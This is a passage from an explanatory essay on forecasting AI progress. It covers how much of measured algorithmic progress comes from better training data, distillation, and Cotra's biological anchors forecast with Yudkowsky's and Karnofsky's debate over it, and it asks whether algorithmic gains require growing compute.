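The experiments on optimizers and model components kept the training text fixed, but developers change the text too. Suppose one developer trains a model on raw web pages in 2020, and another uses the same design and compute in 2024 on text picked for its clear explanations. If the second model scores higher, an analyst who records only compute, score and date will credit the difference to algorithms, because algorithmic progress in these estimates means any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

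How much of the measured gain comes from better data depends on how performance is measured. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that better data greatly improves benchmark scores but only slightly lowers the loss on a fixed collection of text. If so, better data had little effect on Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, which used loss, and a larger effect on the newer estimates, which used benchmarks. Better data may therefore explain some of the apparent speed-up from the 2024 estimate to the newer ones.

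Gundlach and colleagues also measured gains by loss, and could not account for all of the progress that Ho and colleagues' trend implies. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, told readers who attributed the rest to data that the team does not claim this, and does not claim to explain improvements in capabilities more broadly.

### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied data and models separately. They took seven public model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings), from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. The table shows the gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP, with one-standard-deviation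 ranges for the yearly rates.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

Recipes and data collections had largely additive effects on the scores. A model that gave each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation across all 49 combinations, so new recipes mostly did not need new data to work.

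The separate compute gains multiply to 44-fold, but the joint yearly rate compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, a developer who switches to the new data first cuts compute 12-fold, and the new recipe then cuts it only another 1.25-fold. In the other order, the recipe cuts compute 3.7-fold and the data about 4-fold. Manifund's *Distinguishing progress in data and algorithms*, a funding proposal for a similar experiment, suggests a Shapley decomposition, which averages over the possible orders. This gives about 7-fold for the data and 2.1-fold for the recipe, so data still accounts for roughly 70% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

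Both figures could be quite different on larger runs. Some model improvements mainly help with long passages or prevent large runs from failing, so they make little difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The researchers think the main contribution of model research was to make larger runs possible. If the old recipe fails at a given size, the gain at that size can't be expressed as a multiplier.

They also suspect that clean text matters less to large models, which have the capacity to learn from good and poor text together. But larger training runs need more text, so the gain from a larger collection could grow with scale. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens by the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs 1.1 trillion by the Chinchilla formula, so a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than 100 times.

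The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with the test's English multiple-choice questions.

Apple researchers measured this effect directly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, kept the top tenth and trained models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. This selection alone gave a 4.7-fold average gain over using the whole pool. On the pool where they compared benchmarks individually, the gain ranged from 1.8-fold on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns to 10.4-fold on easy science questions. But on 39 other benchmarks, a model trained this way scored 44.2, while one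 trained on an existing general-purpose selection scored 46.3. Part of the gain came from preparing the model for particular tests, and forecasters should not expect that part to carry over to a broad capability that nobody has a test for.

### Millidge's case for data

A year before the 2026 experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls this the best case for that view he knows of. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better scores. He attributes the improvement to Qwen3's larger training set, which he says includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He compares the change to coaching a child for an exam. He also cites spending on data labelling.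 Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that provide it, each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year, much of it from AI developers.

Millidge wrote from experience and offered no measurements, but he proposed training old and new models on both old and new data, and he strongly expected the data to make the bigger difference. The 2026 result supports his prediction, but it is only a partial test because the collections were mostly drawn from the same web archive and the researchers did not study the synthetic and expert-written material he had in mind.

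METR counts a 31-fold speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants train on a fixed dataset, so large gains are possible without better data, at least from a weak starting point. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he is not convinced that better data can fully account for the measured gain. He still thinks data explains recent progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew.

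A commenter on Byrnes's post questions whether it makes sense to separate gains from data and gains from algorithms. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games, so its better data came from a better algorithm. A set of mathematics problems with checkable answers is of little use for reinforcement learning until there is a training method that works. In such cases neither the data nor the algorithm would have produced the gain alone, so any division of the credit is partly a convention.

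Comparisons of public models rarely show whether a gain came from data or algorithms either. Another commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on a commonsense test while using about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence for the role of algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. Better tuning or unpublished methods could also explain the difference.

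### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation adds a further problem, because the compute used to train the teacher model can go uncounted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Counting only the student's training gives a gain of about 33-fold. But BERT had to be trained first, and training both models took 1.03 times as much compute as training BERT alone. If ten such students share one teacher, each accounts for 13% of BERT's compute (a 10% share of the teacher's training plus 3% for its own), and the gain is about 8-fold.

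Distillation saves compute for a developer who can use an existing teacher model, but it saves none for the first developer to reach the teacher's level. It therefore adds far more to catch-up progress than to frontier progress, which is the kind that matters for compute anchors.

Producing synthetic data also takes compute that can go uncounted. Nemotron-CC, a public collection of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages. If that model had 10 billion parameters, generating the text at 2 FLOP per parameter per token would take 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the model's own training or reading the original pages. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. If a developer made the collection only to train that model, an analyst who left out the compute used to generate the text would overestimate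 the model's training efficiency about 1.6-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that uncounted compute of this kind may distort its own estimate of how compute affects capability.

Byrnes thinks distillation is also the main reason the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen about 3-fold a year. One commenter objected that distillation should give one large improvement and nothing afterwards. Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size gets better whenever its teacher does, so a developer with a better teacher can reach the same score with a smaller student. If he is right, the price will keep falling only as long as developers keep building better teachers.

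### Where nanochat's 600-fold saving came from

Byrnes splits the fall in cost from GPT-2 to nanochat into four factors and gives data the largest share, but only one of the four factors has a source. The shares below are on a logarithmic scale.

| Cause | Factor | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | FLOP per dollar rising 30% a year for seven years |
| Learning algorithm | 5 | 25% | Guess |
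| Fitting the software to the chips | 2.5 | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | Guess |

Byrnes's factors multiply to 600 because he was checking whether his view could fit the known total. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Andrej Karpathy (2026) credits the same four causes for his model's low cost but does not say how much each one saved.

Counting operations gives a rough check on Byrnes's estimate, though it can't separate algorithms from data. Nanochat's first record run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half of what its eight chips could do in the three hours. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 chips that could each do about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If those chips were also busy half the time, GPT-2 took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 27 times as much as nanochat. Algorithms and data together would then have cut the cost 27-fold, somewhat less than Byrnes's 40-fold, and cheaper operations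 would have cut it 22-fold instead of 15-fold.

A later change to nanochat comes closer to isolating the effect of data. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, was the main change in a run that cut training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.4-fold gain. Each of the other records set in February and March 2026 cut training time by 4% to 11%. Karpathy had already tried three other datasets, and all three made the results worse. The 1.4-fold figure is approximate because he also changed the model's depth and the length of training, and three of the seven repeat runs fell just short of GPT-2's score.

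### A constant factor, a steeper slope or a finite stock?

If better text acts like more text, it brings a constant-factor gain. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) models quality roughly this way, linking it to the dataset's effective size. Suppose each token of the better text is worth q ordinary tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, the number of training tokens, D, becomes q × D, so a model of the same size reaches the same loss with 1/q as many tokens and 1/q as much compute at any scale. *Scaling Laws Revisited* cites a consistent result from a 2022 study of machine translation, in which moderate noise in the data shifted the scaling curve without changing its exponent.

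Filtering out poor text doesn't behave like this over a wide enough range. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. On the smallest sample, the raw text gave the worst results when compute was scarce and the best when it was plentiful. A model with 15 million parameters always did better with most of the five filters, but for models with 330 million or more, the raw text eventually beat all of them. Large enough models even improved when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order.

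The gain from a fixed filter therefore shrinks with compute and eventually becomes a loss. Mohri and colleagues project from samples of up to 10 billion tokens that training on the full archive of 240 trillion would overtake training on text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the largest training run they cite, and they extrapolate to 24,000 times as much text, so the date of any crossover is very uncertain. Developers can delay the loss by filtering less as they scale up. The Apple researchers found it best to keep the top 3% of their pool at 10²⁰ FLOP, and estimated that the best share would be about 30% at 10²³ FLOP.

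Strict filters also leave too little text for the largest models. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl, has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion by the Chinchilla rule. Training it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and leading developers already have enough compute for that. Repeating text brings diminishing returns after about four passes, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline supply only 15 trillion tokens. The whole internet holds an estimated 200 to 500 trillion tokens, but most of that text is lower quality.

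Gains from selecting better text from a fixed archive cannot continue at 1.5-fold a year indefinitely, because developers will eventually find the best selection for each budget. Further gains would have to come from new material, such as work by paid experts, synthetic text or practice environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of such material, for example if models needed millions of recordings of people doing every job, would slow the acceleration of AI progress but probably not prevent it. The 2019–2025 trend in public web collections provides little evidence about the effect of such shortages, since it doesn't include the cost of producing new data.

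## Did the biological anchors forecast fail because it assumed steady progress?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could transform the economy, at about 2050. It is too early to call the forecast false, but many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to start in 2027. The clearest error in Cotra's inputs was that the rate of algorithmic progress was too slow. A faster steady rate may not be the right correction, because some of the gain may have come from a single earlier breakthrough.

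### Moravec's brain-based forecast

People had been using estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast when AI would arrive for decades before Cotra. In the 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only the right theory was missing. His student Hans Moravec, who worked on robot vision, disagreed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes the calculation behind Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion, then scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion for the whole brain. He predicted from the falling cost of computing that a $10,000 machine would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

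In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky writes that Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010. AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Moravec's book gives that date only for a $10 million supercomputer with enough computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) describes his earlier forecast as humanlike performance in personal computers in forty years, or about 2028. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow.

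Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind, but developers of modern AI also use enormous amounts of compute for training, which hardly anyone in 1988 would have thought to count. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese article about an interview with Moravec, reports that he thinks AI is roughly on his schedule. But he had expected programmers to write AI's abilities as separate modules, and did not foresee that neural networks would learn them from data.

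### Cotra's anchors and her rate of progress

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* explains that Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, combined six anchors into one probability distribution for the training compute needed with 2020 algorithms. The distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. One anchor is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Three assume a neural network about as large as the brain and differ in the length of the tasks it must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another assumes a network whose size matches the information in the human genome, and the last counts the computation in all animal brains over evolution.

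She then assumed that better algorithms would halve these requirements every two to three years, a gain of 1.26- to 1.41-fold a year. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, she admits she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. She also used Christiano's reading of Grace's six domains, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

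Cotra chose a slower rate of algorithmic progress than most of this evidence suggested, for three reasons. Researchers had worked directly on the narrow tasks in these studies, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Improvements to such a model would have to carry over from other tasks. Halving the total compute needed might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust the rate upward instead.

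This rate covered only incremental progress. Cotra considered breakthroughs mainly when interpreting the result. Her model estimates when one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, but somebody might find a cheaper route first, which by itself would make her probabilities too low. Data, testing or regulation could also delay AI after the compute was affordable, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the chances of transformative AI for dates as near as 2025 and understate them for dates as distant as 2075, when an "entirely different path" would be more likely.

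### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that no adjustment to the rate could fix this method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive in the year computers could draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems informative only because people know so little about how either one turns computation into intelligence.

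On his account, the arrival date depends on the hardware available, what researchers know, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph of available hardware but nothing comparable for the other two. As researchers learn more, they need less hardware to build AI, so any estimate of the hardware needed based on today's methods will probably be too high eventually, but forecasters can't tell from this when that will happen.

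A character in the essay who represents Open Philanthropy replies that the halving rate already allows for better methods. Yudkowsky answers that he expects researchers to use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", rather than a more efficient version of the method Cotra assumed. That method is to train a network of 300 trillion parameters through 10 trillion updates, at a price that falls each year. Researchers have a strong incentive to look for a cheaper method, since whoever finds one could build transformative AI first. If the assumed method would not succeed until 2050, they would have thirty years to find another.

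He gave two historical examples. Around 2006, somebody estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AI was far away. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, turned out to need far less computation than rerunning evolution. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Its designers could not have trained one much larger neural network instead, because deep networks did not yet work well. A forecaster who studied the compute used by leading methods then would have learned little about how deep learning would use it.

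Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's flexible assumptions had let her arrive at a comfortable answer. He cited Charles Platt's half-joking law that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's median did. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that a collection of past forecasts fits the law only loosely, and that his own median was forty years away. The match with Platt's law is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion, but the halving rate was a matter of judgement, and it strongly affected the date.

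### Running the rate backwards

To test the rate, Yudkowsky applied it to the past. If compute needs halve every two to three years, researchers using only pre-2017 methods should have been able to match GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice its compute (about one halving). Researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute (three or four halvings). Yudkowsky did no experiment, and he left the other side's answer blank because he could not predict it.

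Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of LSTMs with Transformers comes close to testing the language example. The Transformer's advantage reached 29-fold in their runs and about 77-fold when they extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute. At Cotra's assumed pace, a 29-fold gain would take 10 to 15 years, and a 77-fold gain 13 to 19 years. The advantage grew with compute, and GPT-2's training run was about 10,000 times as large as their largest LSTM run.

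Better tuning might narrow the gap, and Yudkowsky's test allows any method known before 2017, including ones that might have beaten this LSTM. The redesigned xLSTM, which performs about as well as Transformers, does not count because it came later. But even the lowest estimate from Ho and colleagues' analysis of published results is a threefold gain, more than the twofold gain that the assumed rate implies. The backtest therefore favours Yudkowsky on language. The Go example remains untested because nobody has given a 2006 program that much compute.

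This is strong evidence against applying a slow, steady rate to every two-year period. It is weaker evidence about the average rate over decades, because Yudkowsky chose a period that contained the Transformer. A 29-fold gain in two years is 5.4-fold a year, well above the 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2012 to 2023.

It also doesn't refute the anchors. A 2016 forecast of the compute needed to reach GPT-2's performance, if based on LSTMs, would have been too high by perhaps one and a half to two orders of magnitude. That is a serious error for a two-year forecast, but small compared with a distribution that covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. The Transformer also left the basic approach in place. Developers still trained large neural networks by gradient descent, and FLOP were still a sensible measure of what training required. To refute an anchor in the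 way Yudkowsky had in mind, researchers would need a method whose compute requirements have little to do with the quantity the anchor estimates.

### Is an anchor still useful if AI arrives by another route?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI by the brute-force training that Cotra modelled. He values her model because it shows when developers could afford even very wasteful methods. Cotra projects that by 2060 they could afford to train AI models ten times the size of a human brain on very demanding tasks. They would also have had forty years to find better algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

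Karnofsky put the probabilities at at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He would normally translate mild surprise into 60% to 65%, but he lowered the 2060 figure because he thought such a dramatic claim carried a burden of proof.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper bound. An estimate is an upper bound only if the assumed method would work, and he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that something close to that design probably would work, given enough compute and decades of further innovation. Events since then favour Karnofsky, because developers have taken Transformers far beyond GPT-3, although they also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

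But an upper bound on the compute needed limits how late AI is likely to come, not how early. Karnofsky also wrote that he would find it hard to understand a probability above 50% that AI would arrive by 2036. The anchors cannot justify that limit, because faster progress or a method that needs less compute could bring the date forward. His case for it was mostly that nobody had given good positive reasons to expect AI so soon. In his reply, he acknowledged that the anchors give no reason to change their mind to someone who has other grounds for expecting AI early.

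Carl Shulman defended the focus on hardware in the discussion under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the research workforce by only a few, so he thought compute deserved the most care in a forecast. Like Hanson, he thought that many software gains depend on better hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy asked whether old methods could match new ones with a reasonable amount of extra compute, for example whether a traditional chess-style search could match AlphaGo. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. On this view, most progress still comes from compute, and new algorithms let it continue. Kosoy replied that this does not support Cotra's use of brain-sized networks, because if today's algorithms reach the end of their range first, researchers will need new ones,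 whose compute requirements may be completely different.

Christiano replied that a critic who says a forecasting method never works should compare it with some alternative, and he thought brain-based forecasts had done fairly well by that standard. Karnofsky likewise thought that Moravec's forecast looked impressive beside the common assumption that human-level AI was nowhere near. Both had ties to the report they were defending, but Yudkowsky did not offer a rival method with a better record. His advice to expect little warning and distrust any specific date is coherent, but it gives little help to somebody who has to plan.

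Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, proposed a compromise. He thought that ordinary progress was probably slower than Cotra assumed, but that occasional breakthroughs made average progress faster and much harder to predict. A forecaster could keep Cotra's framework but replace the six anchors with a different distribution for the compute needed. This answers the complaint about the particular anchors, but the forecaster still needs a basis for choosing that distribution.

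### Which inputs were wrong?

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, using five years of data. He relied on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's figures with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of compute, but had ignored that developers were running each training job for longer. Their largest error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold a year, when Epoch AI estimated 3.0-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

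Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the growth they assumed in physical compute, about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for that growth happens to be 3.6-fold. The table shows how much each correction matters if the gap to transformative AI in 2020 was 12 orders of magnitude, as Alexander supposes, and every rate stays constant.

| Inputs | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
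|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Efficiency corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute. Cotra's caution explains only part of this. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's halving time unchanged, her rate would have been 1.7-fold a year, which would have closed about 30% of the gap between her 1.3 and 3.0. Alexander blames the rest on her choice of evidence, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

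Alexander judges the anchors themselves favorably in his review. He thinks the most plausible one is a brain-sized network that must plan over hours to days. That anchor lies near the middle of Cotra's range, so removing all the others would barely change her estimate. He admits this could be luck. Nobody will know how accurate the anchor is until somebody builds the AI whose compute it estimates.

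Alexander also concludes that no new paradigm had been needed by 2026. Scaling laws had mostly held, and he considers the arrival around 2024 of models that use extra compute to reason before answering a notable change, but not the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had predicted. It might qualify by a looser standard, because these models use computing power differently from the models of 2020, with much more of it used while answering. Cotra's model had no input for that. Yudkowsky wrote that even a better version of mixture-of-experts would upset her calculation if it saved compute faster than the assumed halving. A sevenfold saving like the one Tian and colleagues measured equals six to eight years of progress at her rate.

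Events up to 2026 don't test Yudkowsky's main prediction either. He expected human-level AI to come by an unfamiliar route if it arrived around 2040, but allowed that it might come from familiar methods if it arrived around 2025. Alexander takes this to mean that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before 2050. Both possibilities imply an earlier date than Cotra's, and so far the first looks more likely.

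Alexander also concludes that the forecast was too confident because Cotra used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the halving time, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Even a model that assumed steady progress could have avoided this overconfidence by trying many possible rates.

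### If one breakthrough supplied much of the gain

Alexander argues that progress was steady and the forecast failed because Cotra's rate was too low. Whether he is right depends on what the 3.0-fold figure measures. It is close to Ho and colleagues' 2.7-fold rate for language models, which covers the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. It may therefore include the 63% a year that a developer appears to gain over an LSTM just by scaling up a modern design, according to Gundlach and colleagues' calculation.

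Cotra's anchors assumed the algorithms of 2020, which already included the Transformer, so a forecaster should leave out the gain from the Transformer. If the 3.0-fold rate includes the full 63%, removing it leaves about 1.8-fold a year. The 2026 experiment that crossed models with data gives a more direct comparison, because its oldest model, GPT-2, is a Transformer. Newer designs and training settings gave 1.24-fold a year, and newer data raised the total to 1.57-fold. Cotra's 1.3-fold lies between these two rates.

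On those figures, her estimate of steady progress was not far off, and correcting it explains much less of the error. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 1.57-fold, closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes 16 years instead of 12. If AI still arrives by 2030, the gap was probably smaller than 12 orders of magnitude, and the error would come from both the anchor and the rate.

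There are good reasons not to draw so strong a conclusion. The crossed experiment used small models and left out post-training, which has brought large gains on some tasks. The Chinchilla correction came after Cotra's report, so it counts as progress beyond her 2020 starting point. Mertens and colleagues estimated a rate of roughly 3.5-fold a year for a period long after the switch from LSTMs, although their estimate depends heavily on including smaller developers.

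The two diagnoses also lead to different forecasts for a period when training runs stop growing. If researchers make new discoveries at a steady pace, efficiency should keep rising about threefold a year as long as they have enough compute for experiments. But if much of the measured gain comes from using an old discovery at larger scale, that part of the gain will stop when training runs stop growing.

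## Can large algorithmic gains be found without more compute?

Researchers could keep improving algorithms if training runs stopped growing, but the record suggests progress would be slower, perhaps half as fast. This is because some improvements help only in large training runs, and because finding and testing improvements also takes compute. The compute needed to find and test an improvement can be very different from the compute needed to benefit from it. For example, the Transformer's inventors tested it on a single machine, but it saves far more compute in a large run than in a small one.

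### Compute needed to benefit from an improvement

Using measurements by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Since 155 is close to the square root of 21,400, holding compute fixed roughly halves the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale. Forethought puts the doubling time at about 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute.

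These figures appear to come from an earlier version of the study. Forethought cites a 91-fold gain for the Transformer at 2017 levels of compute, while the latest version gives 77-fold. The eight-year period is also doubtful, because Epoch AI converts a gain of just over 20,000-fold from the same experiments into 2.23-fold a year, which implies about 12 years. Over 12 years, a 155-fold gain is about 1.5-fold a year.

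Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. In the latest version of the study, the other changes, excluding the Chinchilla correction, together give a gain of about 2.7-fold, or 18% a year from 2017 to 2023. But the study leaves out most gains from data. The 2026 experiment that combined old and new models with old and new text found a 15-fold gain over six years at a fixed 10¹⁹ FLOP, mostly from the text. So developers who never increased their training compute would still have made real progress.

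Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, also depends on scale, though nobody has measured how its gain varies with compute. This training strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so the model has to succeed sometimes. If a small model solves a problem once in a million attempts, developers must run about a million attempts to get one useful example, compared with about ten for a larger model that succeeds one time in ten.

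Forethought points out that scale dependence makes the past a poorer guide to what would happen if compute stopped growing now, so we can't conclude that progress would halve. If larger runs make new kinds of improvement worthwhile, researchers whose runs are stuck at 10²⁷ FLOP may have many more improvements left to find than researchers stuck at 10¹⁸ would have had. They may also have fewer. Nobody has explored that range for long enough to know.

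### Compute needed to discover an improvement

Published experiments suggest that many discoveries took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements that developers used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the hardware's speed. The table gives some examples.

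| Improvement | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Processes all tokens at once | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Simplifies normalisation | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides the memory for training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
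| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes attention with less movement of data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

One H100 chip, running at 40% of its top speed, could repeat every experiment in the Transformer paper in about 28 hours. Developing ZeRO took almost no arithmetic, because it gives the same mathematical result as ordinary training and so could be tested without training a model to the end. But testing it properly required a large cluster. A quarter of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations to develop.

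Barnett then asked how many of these improvements researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This count gives tiny and enormous improvements equal weight. Of the two changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total, the Transformer's experiments would have fitted easily under the cap, but the Chinchilla correction's would have exceeded it. Google DeepMind confirmed the correction by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 15,000 times as much as all the Transformer experiments together.

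Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. They are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because people with less compute would probably waste less of it. Excluding improvements that used negligible compute, the amount used to develop new ones has been rising 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap on compute would hinder algorithmic progress more. Part of the rise may have occurred only because researchers had bigger clusters available.

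Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, is more pessimistic about progress with fixed compute. In a model of 165 million parameters, his team combined three improvements that work at any size and measured a 3.5-fold gain. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to improvements that need large amounts of compute, nearly all of them the Transformer and its derivatives. He infers that researchers need large amounts of compute to find the next ones.

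The Transformer doesn't fit that inference well. Its benefit depends heavily on scale, but it already beat the LSTM about eightfold in Gundlach and colleagues' small runs, and its inventors discovered it using eight chips. Tom Davidson similarly objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few runs are at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That's a fair point about today's companies, though Barnett's record shows that much smaller experiments were often enough in the past.

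### Why small experiments mislead researchers

Random variation makes some useless ideas look good. Suppose researchers test 100 changes that do nothing, and chance shifts each measured efficiency by about 5%. The best of them will typically look like a 12% improvement. When a larger test shows no gain, researchers may conclude that the idea failed to scale, although it didn't work at the smaller scale either.

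Real gains can also fade as models get larger. Some techniques, probably including text filtering, give a small model something that a larger model learns without them. Other techniques have settings that work at one model size but make a larger training run unstable.

The opposite mistake is to reject an idea because it solves a problem that small models don't have. For example, multi-query attention saves memory, but small models already had enough. According to Epoch AI, training on human feedback and training for long reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on models the size of GPT-2. A design that improves faster with scale can also perform worse in every small-scale comparison.

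More compute makes good ideas easier to spot. If a new design is only 1.5 times as efficient at the scale of the test, mediocre tuning can hide the gain. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. At today's scale, an awful implementation might be 100 times as efficient as the LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but the gain would still be obvious. Researchers without that compute would need better judgement, or a theory for predicting which ideas will scale.

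### Sutton's bitter lesson and Byrnes's alternative

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers keep overrating their own cleverness. They try to build human knowledge into their programs, and then a simpler method that makes better use of growing compute overtakes them. His examples include chess and Go. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his claim as being that breakthroughs since the 1950s, and more evidently since 2010, have come from methods that make better use of growing compute.

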